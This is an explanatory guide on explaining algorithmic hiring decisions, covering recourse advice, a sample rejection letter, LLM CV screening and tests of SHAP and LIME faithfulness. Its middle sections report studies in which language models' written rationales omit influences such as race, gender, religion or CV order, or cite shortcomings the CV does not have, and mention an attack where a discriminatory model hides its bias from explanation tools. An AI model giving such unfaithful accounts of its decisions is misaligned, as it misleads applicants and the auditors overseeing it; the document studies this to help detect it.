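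Counterfactuals can also hide what mattered most. US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Official guidance suggests comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. Either comparison sets a baseline, as a contribution chart does. Barocas and colleagues note that a decision may have depended largely on something the person can't change, while the counterfactual suggests a small change to something else. The person would then wrongly believe that the outcome had been under their control. A rejection letter therefore needs both contributions to show what counted against the candidate and counterfactuals to show what would have been enough.

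### Predictors, causes and CV edits

A feature can predict suitability without causing it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of a company that screens software engineers. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Studying for the degree teaches software engineering, but GitHub activity only results from skill, and free tools can fake it by publishing trivial changes every day. If rejected candidates follow advice to be more active, activity stops being a reliable sign of skill. Once the company retrains its model, the model no longer rewards activity, and candidates who followed the advice are rejected again.

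Ana could reach 0.450 by typing one more skill into her CV. If many applicants did that, a retrained model would give skills less weight. If the weight fell from 3.0 to 2.5 and everything else stayed the same, Ana would score 0.366 with seven skills, which is lower than her current score with six.

König and colleagues tested this in simulations and on college admissions data. They deliberately made it easier to change an effect of being qualified than a cause, and the ordinary counterfactual advice was then to change the effect. In the college example, the acceptance rate of those who had followed this advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining. When advice targeted only causes of qualification, acceptance rates stayed the same in every setting. In their theory, however, even a real degree can lose its value if the people told to get one differ from those who already had one.

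They conclude that organisations should recommend only changes that can make a person better qualified. This rules out many of the changes a hiring model might suggest. A model may have learned from recruiters to mark down people with long gaps, but that doesn't show that a gap makes anyone worse at the job. The employer should tell Ana that her gap lowered her score, but should not present shortening it as a way to become better qualified. The employer can recommend learning a missing skill if the job really needs it.

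### What happens when she reapplies

By the time Ana applies again, the employer may have changed the model or the threshold, as Arbetsförmedlingen did in 2023. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that advice can also stop working because the population follows a trend.

When places are limited, a candidate's result also depends on how much other people improve. Suppose the same 60 people compete for another ten interviews. Ana has gained a year of experience and scores 0.426, while the candidates who were in places 11, 13, 14 and 15 have each learned one more skill. Tenth place now requires a score of 0.44 instead of 0.40, and Ana comes eleventh. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) gives a similar example in which rejected candidates are advised to reach 0.51. One does so but is still not selected because a stronger newcomer has arrived.

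Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated applicants acting on such advice over 50 rounds. They started with 100 applicants for ten places and added eight to twelve newcomers in each later round. They defined reliability as the share of people who got a place among those who had acted on the advice and reached the previous round's threshold. In one version, where people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing, reliability was close to zero when about half or more of them followed it and at least nine newcomers arrived each round. That version is harsh because everyone who follows the advice lands exactly on the old threshold and ties with the others. Reliability was volatile in the more realistic versions, and only a few combinations of settings made the advice dependable.

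Barocas and colleagues report a proposal to honour the advice even if the model has since changed. An employer that uses a fixed threshold could guarantee anyone who makes the stated change an interview for a comparable vacancy within six months. If it has only ten interview places, it can't promise that to everyone, but it can count how many people who followed its advice later got an interview, and publish the figure.

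### Contesting the decision

Advice helps with the next application, but Ana may want to challenge the decision on this one. Huang and Grote argue that a single counterfactual can't serve both purposes, because advice has to concern things she can change and evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she can't. In their example, a candidate called Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. An employer that reports only the smallest change would tell him about the experience. They hold that he should also be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even though it isn't the smallest change.

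Covering every combination of protected characteristics would take many counterfactual statements. A model might reject a woman who isn't white and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Three protected characteristics, each with one alternative value, give seven combinations to test. An employer that chooses which results to disclose can also leave out the ones that reflect badly on it. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals they choose themselves.

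The limit matters to employers because every answer reveals something about the model. Ana's own score and one changed score for each of the four features are enough to calculate all the weights and the constant, so the table of her counterfactuals already reveals the whole model. An employer that wants to keep a model secret could answer only "yes" or "no". For a model this simple, secrecy does little more than preserve the employer's chance of catching people who edit their CVs.

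Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find errors in the data, as Huang and Grote point out, so the letter still has to show the recorded values.

### A notice to Ana

The notice below assumes that Ana passed every hard filter, that the threshold was fixed and that no recruiter opened her application. It limits the result to one vacancy, and the pymetrics data give some support for this. Bommasani and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through the 495 applicable models, and every applicant passed at least one. The applicants had applied to positions using only 1.23 different models on average, so someone who was rejected may never have been assessed by a model they would pass. But because every applicant passed at least one model, an employer has no basis for telling Ana she is unsuitable for work in general.

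> Dear Ana,
>
> We are not inviting you to an interview for this vacancy. Software scored your application, and no recruiter read it.
>
> You met all the formal requirements. You scored 37.8 out of 100, and we invited everyone who scored 40 or more. The hiring team set this threshold on 3 March, expecting to interview about ten people. The score estimates how likely our recruiters would have been to mark you as suitable, not how well you would do the job.
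>
> The software used these four facts:
>
> - You have 6 of the 10 required skills (average applicant: 7). With 7, you would have scored 45.0.
> - You have 4 years of experience (average: 5). With 5, you would have scored 42.6.
> - You left your last job 10 months ago (average: 4). With 8 months, you would have scored 40.1.
> - Your commute would take 30 minutes (average: 25). With 25, you would have scored 40.1.
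>
> Any one of these changes would have been enough if the other facts had stayed the same. Compared with the average applicant, your skills and the time since your last job lowered your score the most, by 7.4 points each.
>
> If any of these facts is wrong, please tell us by 28 March. An employee will correct it and recalculate your score, and we will invite you if it reaches 40. Until then you can also ask a recruiter to read your application, or ask us what you would have scored with other values.
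>
> If you want to apply to us again, we suggest learning one of the four skills listed at the end of this letter, because the job needs them. We test skills at the interview, so please add only those you have. The time since your last job will keep growing while you learn, and with our current model a course of more than four months could cancel out the gain.
>
> This result applies only to this vacancy. We may change the model or the threshold before the next one, so we can't promise you an interview.

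## Explain scores produced by language models

The notice to Ana could list four facts and their effects because her score came from a formula. If an employer has a language model read her CV, the score has no formula behind it, but it usually comes with a paragraph that appears to explain it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) observes that many organisations use general-purpose language models for screening without adapting them to the task. The model's paragraph is easy to produce and reads well, but the same model generates both it and the score, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model arrived at the score.

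### How the model produces a score and a rationale

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token. The screening software combines the vacancy, the CV and an instruction such as "Rate this candidate from 1 to 10 and explain your rating" into a prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it gives "7" 55%, "6" 30% and "8" 15%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. If the software always picks the most probable token, the candidate gets a 7, but if it draws at random according to the probabilities, the same candidate gets a 6 about three times in ten.

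A rationale can influence a language model's score only if the model writes the rationale before the score. Even then, the score also depends on the rest of the prompt, so a detail such as the candidate's name can change the score without appearing in the rationale, or can change both.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. If a language model rated Ana lower because of her ten-month gap, but its rationale mentioned only her missing skills, the rationale would be incomplete. If the rationale cited her commute, but the model would have rated her the same with any commute, it would be unsound. Every statement about Ana in either rationale could still be true, so checking those statements would not reveal the problem.

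### What the rationales left out

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on real CVs from the IT sector, changing only details that signal race or gender, such as the name. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the versions almost equally. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, made interview rates differ by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

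The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the written justifications they checked. They searched for keywords and had another model, GPT-4o, review the texts from settings with significant differences. They also examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, and found no mention there either. In open models, whose internals they could inspect, they identified and neutralised the patterns that correspond to race and gender, and the gaps fell below 2.5 points. This is strong evidence that those models' decisions depended on race and gender.

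Asking for a rationale also changed some decisions. With one company's description in the prompt, three commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also restricted selection to the top 10%. An employer can't score candidates without a rationale and generate one later for those who complain, because the second run might reach a different decision.

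*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such omissions. One language model reads a few applications and suggests details that might affect decisions. Software then creates two versions of each application that differ in one of these details, and the model under test decides on both. A detail counts as an unmentioned influence if it changes decisions significantly but the model mentions it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

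All seven models tested on 1,336 applications for a software engineering job had at least one influence that their reasoning didn't mention, with an effect of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. Most of these influences concerned gender or race. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured Spanish speakers, although the vacancy didn't ask for any language. Many other influences, such as living close to the workplace, did appear in the reasoning. A rationale may well contain real reasons, but its reader can't tell what is missing.

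An example from the same study's lending test shows why such omissions are hard to spot. Adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In one answer, the model described the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern, and in the other it said good credit outweighed the same debt. Neither answer mentioned religion. A loan officer who checked the figures would have found nothing wrong with either answer.

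The demographic findings may already be out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models released over three years and found that the direction of bias had reversed over time. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male candidates, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black candidates, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant difference by race or gender. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found no significant overall effect of names in four recent open models.

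They did find that the order of the CVs mattered. When the models compared two CVs, all four picked the stronger one significantly more often if it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time if it came first. A rationale that praised the winner's skills would leave out the effect of order. Employers can avoid this effect by having the model score each CV separately and then comparing the scores, as in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026).

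Models can also cite a shortcoming that doesn't exist when they reject someone. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models quiz questions with several possible answers, each accompanied by a short profile. When asked why they had ruled an answer out, the models often cited a fact as missing from its profile. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain that fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added it and asked the question again. In one of three test designs, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two showed no clear difference.

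The 32% comes from small models answering questions about films and people, so it should not be applied to hiring. But recruiters can easily use the first check. If a rationale cites "no project management experience", someone should look for project management in the CV before the letter goes out.

### What two commercial platforms showed recruiters

Commercial platforms already show recruiters such rationales. For *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, staff of the campaign group Privacy International signed up for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and applied for vacancies they had created themselves. The group's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how they created ten identical vacancies for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and sent the same CV to all ten vacancies for each role. They then repeated the test with CVs that ChatGPT had written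 from the job advert and a list of the applicant's previous jobs.

On Talenteria, the human-written legal officer CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist CV between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving the technologist CV a 28% match in eight of ten cases. The ChatGPT versions scored higher on both platforms. ChatGPT's technologist CV scored 4.57 on Talenteria (once 4.4), and its scores on Manatal included both 55% and 78%. It received these scores even though it still had the placeholder "Degree, subject, institution – if applicable" in place of a degree.

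ChatGPT had the advert to work from, so its CVs repeated the advert's wording. A person who did the same might have scored just as well, so the result doesn't show that the software preferred AI authorship as such. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of wording from that of qualifications by having eleven models each write a cover letter for the same 500 candidates. Nine models then scored the applications. The scores depended on which model had written the letter, largely because the letters differed in how closely they matched the advert and how readable they were.

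The effect was small when the evaluators also saw the CV. The most favoured writers gained an average of 0.12 points on a ten-point scale. In the worst pairing of writers, however, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place to a weaker one because of this effect. A complete explanation of such a score would therefore have to cover how the application was written as well as what the candidate can do.

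Talenteria and Manatal both displayed an AI-written summary beside the score. Talenteria gave one legal officer candidate 7 out of 10. The reasons given in the summary were less than three years of relevant experience, when a higher score required seven, and a lack of depth in human rights and legal advocacy. Nothing showed how many points the candidate lost for each shortcoming. The wording of the summaries also varied between identical candidates. On Manatal, adding a requirement for one of the United Nations' official languages raised a candidate's match from 60% to 70%, although the CV didn't list any languages. The software may have counted English because the CV was written in it, but a recruiter couldn't tell.

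Talenteria let employers set questions that could disqualify a candidate, and Privacy International set one asking which programming languages the candidate knew. The expected answer was Java, C++, C#, Python and JavaScript. A candidate who listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL got one star out of four and the label "No match". The software's stated reasons were that Java and C# were missing and that the candidate had named languages that weren't on the list. The second reason is absurd, and the explanation was specific enough that a candidate who received it could see the fault and contest it.

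The score didn't always determine the outcome either. Privacy International set Talenteria to reject everyone who scored below 6, which should have removed every technologist. It rejected only two, who both scored 2.83, and did not reject others with the same score. To explain those two rejections, an employer would need a log of how the software sorted the applications.

Talenteria (2026) accepted that such scores may vary somewhat, and pointed out that human recruiters vary too. It denied intentionally favouring AI-written CVs and attributed their advantage to matching terms. Since the test, it has moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5 models, started extracting more specific criteria from each job description and allowed recruiters to override the score. Manatal did not respond. The test used only two people's CVs and Talenteria's product has since changed, so the results can't provide a current error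 rate for either platform.

Talenteria also releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a different model, so two candidates for the same job may get scores that aren't comparable. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored the same CVs higher than GPT-5.2 did. Roy and colleagues looked for the score out of 100 that best separated each model's own "shortlist" and "reject" decisions. It was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so a score of 60 would usually have meant "shortlist" for the first model and "reject" for the other two. An explanation should name the model version, and the employer should reconsider the threshold whenever the version changes.

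### Infer the weights by varying the profiles

An employer can find out what affects the score by experiment instead of relying on the explanation the model writes. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment for full-stack developers on a large European freelance marketplace.

1. They chose the attributes to vary, such as skills, experience, daily rate, reputation and first name, and a few realistic values for each.
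2. They built every possible combination, which gave 10,800 freelancer profiles, and paired each with 16 project descriptions.
3. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the chance of hiring for all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale, three times each, and averaged the ratings.
4. They fitted a linear regression, which estimates how many points each attribute adds or subtracts.

In real profiles, experienced freelancers also tend to have more reviews and higher rates, so it is hard to tell which trait affects the score. Here every level of experience appeared equally often with every rate and reputation, so any difference in average score between experience levels has to come from experience itself. The table shows some of the effects, compared with a freelancer who fully matches the project.

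| Difference from the matching freelancer | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work, but the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding first name | Close to 0 |

A freelancer with too little experience and very different skills would lose about 2.95 points. Sums like this account for 90% of the variation in the scores. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, so the sum for any one profile is typically off by about 0.4 points (1.3 × √0.1). That is accurate enough to tell applicants what generally affects their scores, but too rough to explain why one applicant scored 6.4 and another 6.6.

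Some of the model's written remarks agreed with the weights. It described a low daily rate as a possible sign of limited experience, and scores fell when the rate was below the client's budget as well as above it. It called part-time work negotiable, and a preference for part-time work had almost no effect on scores.

Some of these average effects differed between groups. For men with Arabic-sounding names, the penalty for too little experience was about 0.07 points smaller than for men with European names, and the penalty for having no track record was about 0.07 points larger. The model relied more on skills and socio-demographic characteristics when it ranked freelancers side by side, so weights inferred from one task should not be used to explain its results on another.

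The inferred weights may not carry over to another job either. Roy and colleagues ran a similar regression for 14 jobs and four models. In 39 of the 56 job-model combinations, some required qualifications affected the score more than others. When the models answered only "shortlist" or "reject", the regression showed such differences in just 15. An employer that wants to infer weights should therefore ask the model for scores.

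The method can only find weights for the features that the experimenters vary. Hoffmann and colleagues gave all profiles the same format, so their regression could not have detected an effect of writing style like the one Pagan and colleagues found.

The employer can test a single candidate's real CV in the same way. If a language model scored Ana, the employer could add a seventh skill to her CV, fill in the gap or change her address, and have the model score each version ten times. The differences between the average scores would show which of these details affected her score, regardless of the reasons in the model's rationale.

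### Compute the score first, then put it into words

Another approach keeps the language model out of the scoring. JobMatchAI, a research system that ranks vacancies for job seekers, computes the match with a visible formula. Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026), in *JobMatchAI*, give its default weights:

match = 0.35 × skills + 0.25 × experience + 0.15 × location + 0.10 × salary + 0.10 × text similarity + 0.05 × company preferences

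Each factor is a number from 0 to 1, and users can change the weights with sliders. The language model gets the six finished factor scores and some supporting links, for example that Kubernetes is related to Docker. It doesn't get the CV or the vacancy. It writes a short text about the result but can't change the result itself.

Vyas and colleagues checked 95 of these texts and found no unsupported claims. Of the 91 texts where at least one factor was weak, 86 mentioned a weakness. But only 67 of the 95 named the factor that had contributed most, and for medium and low matches the share was under 60%. The researchers searched for keywords, so they may have missed some indirect references. Separating the scoring from the wording seems to prevent unsupported claims better than it prevents omissions. A fixed template would name the largest factor every time. Ana's notice has only four facts,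 so her employer has little reason to use a language model for it.

The formula's text similarity factor compares embeddings of the CV and the vacancy, each a vector of 384 numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers why one pair of texts gets 0.7 and another 0.5. This factor can change the match by at most 0.10, but the embeddings also help select which vacancies the formula scores. In tests, the first 100 search results contained only 35% of the relevant vacancies, so the rest had no score to explain.

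The skills factor is easier to understand but depends on what the software extracts from the CV. In tests on 45 CVs, 94% of the skills it extracted were correct, but it found only 12% of the skills the CVs contained. The basic skills factor is the number of skills shared by the candidate and the vacancy, divided by the number of different skills in their two lists combined. If a candidate has exactly the five skills a vacancy requires and the software finds all five, the factor is 1 and adds 0.35 to the match. If it finds only one, the factor is 0.2 and adds 0.07, apart from a possible bonus for related skills.

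If extraction misses skills, the language model would accurately report a weak skills factor even for a candidate who has every skill. An audit that compares the text with the factor scores would find no error. JobMatchAI lets users check their extracted profile, which is the best point to catch extraction mistakes. A more generous extraction setting found about half of the skills, and about a third of what it extracted was wrong, but it still ranked vacancies slightly better.

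### Quote the CV and report the spread

A language model may be useful for deciding whether "kept inventory records for two warehouses" counts as experience in stock control. The employer can have the model label one requirement at a time as present, absent or unclear, and quote the passage that supports the label. Software can check that the quotation appears word for word in the CV, and a recruiter can judge whether it fits the requirement. The employer could calculate Ana's share of required skills from these labels. If the model overlooked a seventh skill, correcting that label would put her on the shortlist.

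The labels need checking. Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for three required qualifications from CVs and had models fill in a form of this kind. Individual models detected between 26% and 87% of the removals. Requiring a quotation should make it harder to mark a missing skill as present. Quotations can't be used to check skills marked as absent, so the employer should send Ana the list of those skills and let her point out any the model missed.

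A correct quotation proves that the evidence is in the CV, but it doesn't prove that the evidence affected the score unless a visible rule computes the score from the labels. If the model gave one overall rating instead, the heading above the quotations should be "What your CV contains", because "What we relied on" would be a guess.

If a language model does give the overall rating, the explanation should also report how much that rating varies. The variation differs greatly between systems. In Hoffmann and colleagues' test, only 2.48% of pairs got different ratings in three runs, and never by more than one point. Pagan and colleagues found an average standard deviation of at most 0.5 points over four runs, also on a ten-point scale. Talenteria's scores for the same legal officer CV spanned 1.73 points. An employer therefore has to measure the variation in its own system, with the prompt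 and settings it uses for real candidates.

Suppose a language model scored Ana's CV ten times and returned 35, 36, 37, 38, 38, 38, 38, 40, 41 and 42. The notice could tell her, "We scored your CV ten times. The scores ranged from 35 to 42, and the middle value was 38." The employer should then base its decision on the middle value. If it used only the first score, the notice would describe nine scores that played no part in the decision.

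Setting the software to always take the most probable token usually makes scores vary much less between runs, but rewording the instruction may still change the score. To learn how much the score can change, the employer has to vary the wording as well as repeat the run.

Ten runs also produce ten rationales, and sending Ana the most convincing one would mislead her. Keeping only the reasons that recur would filter out some chance remarks, but it would not make the explanation complete, because a model can omit the same influence every time. In the justifications that Karvonen and Marks checked, models consistently omitted the influence of race and gender.

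## Check that the explanation matches the model

A contribution chart can misrepresent the model as badly as a written rationale can, but its numbers make it easier to test. A developer needs only the model, the explanation software and a few hundred past cases. The tests matter most for post hoc explanations. They matter less for Ana's chart because her employer can calculate it exactly from the formula.

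### Change a feature and run the model again

The simplest test is to take a feature that the chart shows as important, reset it to its baseline value, run the model again and compare the change in the score with the feature's contribution. Ana's chart gives her skills −7.4 points. If she had 70% of the required skills, like the average applicant, she would score 45.0 instead of 37.8, a rise of about 7 points, so the chart passes. It would fail if the score hardly moved or fell. The developer should also reset features that the chart ranks low or leaves out, because a large change in the score would mean that the chart understates or omits their effect.

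A correct SHAP chart can seem to fail this test when features interact. In the earlier example of two features that together lower a score by 45.3 points, SHAP gives each half of that, but resetting just one of them raises the score by 31.8 points. It is therefore better to reset many combinations of features and calculate

error = average of (change implied by the contributions − actual change)²

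*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, describes a measure of this kind called infidelity. It won't reach zero if features interact, but it should be clearly lower for the original chart than for one with the same contributions shuffled among the features. Checking that the contributions add up to the right total is a much weaker test, which SHAP passes by design.

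Resetting features can also create impossible applicants, such as an Ana with no experience who left her last job ten months ago. The model may score such inputs erratically, and the test would then measure that erratic behavior. Sarpong and Commey also describe an attack in which a discriminatory model doesn't discriminate on artificial inputs, so LIME and SHAP explanations don't reveal its discrimination. Using replacement values from similar real applicants reduces the problem. Retraining the model without the feature avoids artificial inputs, but it takes a lot of computation and tests a different model from the one that scored Ana.

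A test can also favour explanation methods that alter inputs in a similar way to the test itself, according to *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026). The paper also found that explanations, especially LIME's, tended to be less faithful where the consensus prediction was wrong, so the test cases should include known mistakes.

Explanation methods fail more often on some data than on others. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness test 6% of the time when the models predicted Californian house prices. When the models predicted wine quality from 11 correlated chemical measurements, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. Employment records also contain many correlated features, so an employer can't rely on a good test result on other data.

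### Run the explanation again

LIME and sampled SHAP use random draws, so the developer should explain the same person's score several times with the same model, changing only the seed, the number that determines the draws. The explanation fails this check if the direction or size of the feature contributions, or the set of top features, changes noticeably.

The recent studies closest to employment predict income from US census records. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used records of 45,960 people in Virginia. With one type of neural network and 100 comparison records, the top three features differed between two runs by more than a randomised reference level in 24% of comparisons. On a credit data set the figure was 49%, and the first feature differed in 43% of comparisons. Yet the contributions changed so little that a measure of their overall distance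 did not flag a problem. When several contributions are nearly equal, a tiny change can reorder them, which would also change a letter that lists "main reasons".

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found the reverse when he changed the input. He trained a random forest on older census data, then replaced exact ages with coarser values. In one version, everyone aged 44 or over counted as 67. Age's SHAP contribution often changed a lot even though the predicted income class stayed the same, but the ranking of features barely changed. An employer therefore has to check both the size of the contributions and their ranking.

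Patel first reran each method on unchanged data to see how much its results varied. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP at the settings he used. In four of the six versions, LIME's contribution for age changed no more than it did through this random variation, so without the reruns he could have mistaken noise for an effect of the coarser ages.

To test the explanation with slightly altered inputs, the employer could change the commute entered for Ana from 30 to 31 minutes. Her score would hardly change, so her chart should hardly change either. A large change in the chart is correct if the model's score jumps. The Austrian client lost 13 points on turning fifty, for example, and a faithful explanation would have to show that drop.

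Using more random draws makes an explanation more stable, and TreeSHAP avoids sampling combinations of features for tree-based models. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the comparison records with a few typical profiles also made reruns agree much more, but on the credit data the top three features then usually differed substantially from those obtained with the full data. A stable explanation can still be wrong, as with the Swedish letters, which always put unemployment duration first. Rerunning the explanation would not have exposed that error.

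Retraining the model with a new seed is a different test, because it changes the model as well. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that overall feature rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets. They proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can do all three of the following: be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. Their remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 models and report ties. That suits a general statement about which features matter, but Ana's letter has to describe the one model that scored her, so grouping related features is the better remedy there.

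### Compare two methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Almost all of them thought the sizes of the contributions could not be compared, because LIME and SHAP report different quantities. The researchers turned these views into six measures of agreement and used them to compare six methods, including LIME and sampled SHAP.

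One of the data sets, COMPAS, describes 4,937 US defendants using seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Agreement on the top five features looked better, but any two lists of five drawn from the same seven features must share at least three. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has twenty features.

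Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements. Of the 14 who had faced the problem at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The 86% reported in the paper as relying on such rules or not knowing what to do were therefore 12 people.

Two methods can also disagree while both are right, because they measure different things. This is the case for Ana's experience, which LIME puts at +4.7 points and SHAP at −4.9. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features and baseline, and that each has used enough samples, before treating a difference as a fault.

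Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence that an explanation matches the model. *XALIGN* (2026), which compared LIME and two versions of SHAP, treats agreement as a practical sign of a robust explanation. But *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) introduced a way for developers to adjust how much methods disagree when they train a model, so methods may agree because the model was trained to make them agree. The methods may also share a flaw, such as relying on descriptions of people who could not exist.

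### Two shared features out of four

Suppose Ana's employer replaces the formula with a random forest that uses eight features and gives her 36 points. To make the two methods comparable, the developer multiplies each LIME slope by the difference between Ana's value for that feature and the average applicant's. Both methods then show that her skills and her gap lowered her score, but rank the features differently. The last column shows what happens when the developer resets one feature at a time to the average applicant's value. All the figures are invented.

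| Feature | Place in SHAP | Place in LIME | Change in score after reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required skills | 1 | 3 | +6 |
| Months since last job | 2 | 1 | +5 |
| Years of experience | 3 | 5 | +3 |
| Commute | 4 | 7 | +2 |
| Number of past employers | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Certificates | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Languages | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Notice period | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The six measures of Krishna and colleagues give very different impressions of these rankings.

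| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top four that both lists contain | 0.50 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists and in the same place | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same direction | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same place and direction | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two full rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.62 |
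| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all 28 pairs of features in the same order | 0.75 |

An employer could choose to publicise the 0.75 and a critic the 0. The 0.50 is no better than chance, because two random lists of four from eight features share two on average. If there were twenty features, two random lists of four would share two or more only about 16% of the time.

The resets support telling Ana, "Compared with the average applicant, your skills and the time since your last job lowered your score." The employer should not send her either list as "your main reasons", even if one looks more sensible. The letter can add changes the employer has tested, such as "With the average applicant's skills, you would have scored 42", because that figure comes from the model and not from an explanation method. It should also show the recorded values, the score and the threshold, but it should not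 rank the reasons or give either method's points. Before dropping the number of past employers, the developer should reset it together with other features, as it may matter only in combination.

### Use a model with known weights

A developer who knows a model's formula also knows the correct contributions. Sampled SHAP applied to Ana's original formula should return the four contributions in her chart. If it returns −5 points for skills instead of −7.4, or gives credit to a feature with a weight of zero, something is wrong with the settings or the code.

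*Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) ran such a test with two features, only one of which determined the outcome. The trained logistic regression had weights of 11.98 and 0.04, and the first feature's SHAP values were about a hundred times as large as the second's. The comparison has to use the trained model's weights, because a model may not learn the rule that generated the data. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a neural network trained on artificial data may rely on features its designers did not intend.

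Setting the weights by hand avoids this. The JobMatchAI formula published by Vyas and colleagues would make a realistic test, because a skills factor 0.2 below the baseline must contribute exactly −0.07 to the match. The developer should also test a model with an interaction, such as the earlier tree that requires both a forklift licence and warehouse experience. TreeInterpreter would fail that test because it splits the credit unequally. A method that passes on these small models may still fail on a forest with hundreds of trees.

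Scores based on CV text need a different kind of test case. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, generate artificial CVs from an explicit causal model. They can change one characteristic, let the change affect everything that depends on it, and produce the matching CV. The difference between the screening model's outputs for the original and changed CVs is the effect an explanation should show. Their measure, order-faithfulness, is how often an explanation correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect. All the methods they tested left substantial room for improvement.

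### Replace the model with a random one

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces a model's learned weights with random ones and explains the same case again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't describe what the model has learned.

Suppose Ana's employer replaces the model's weights with random values of 0.5 for skills, −0.1 for experience, 0.04 for months since her last job and 0.01 for the commute. Compared with the average applicant, her employment gap now raises her log-odds by 0.24 and her skills lower them by 0.05. A chart that still showed both lowering her score equally would fail the check. A random forest has no weights of this kind to replace, so the developer can train it on shuffled outcomes instead.

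*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that feature-removal methods such as SHAP reliably pass this test. It also explained the original model twice to separate the effect of random weights from sampling noise.

Passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because a chart with every direction reversed would also change with the weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model, so a failure should be investigated too. The paper also notes that the original tests disregarded the direction of contributions.

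### Record the results and set pass marks

Researchers have not agreed on standard tests or pass marks. Sarpong and Commey say that no single measure is authoritative, and their ten-item checklist covers what to report but not how good a result must be. An employer therefore has to set its own pass marks, and can base them on what candidates will see. The following marks are a proposal for a chart like Ana's.

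| Test | What to record | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reset features | Implied and actual changes | Right direction for every feature shown; typical error below 1 point |
| Rerun 20 times | Direction, size and place of each feature | Same directions every time; sizes within 1 point in 19 runs |
| Second method | Overlap, directions and the overlap expected by chance | None; investigate the differences |
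| Known weights | Correct and reported contributions | Within 0.5 points |
| Random model | Similarity to the original chart, and between reruns | No more similar than a shuffled chart |

Ana's smallest bar is 2.4 points, so an error of 1 point could not reverse its direction. A chart with smaller bars needs a stricter error limit or fewer bars.

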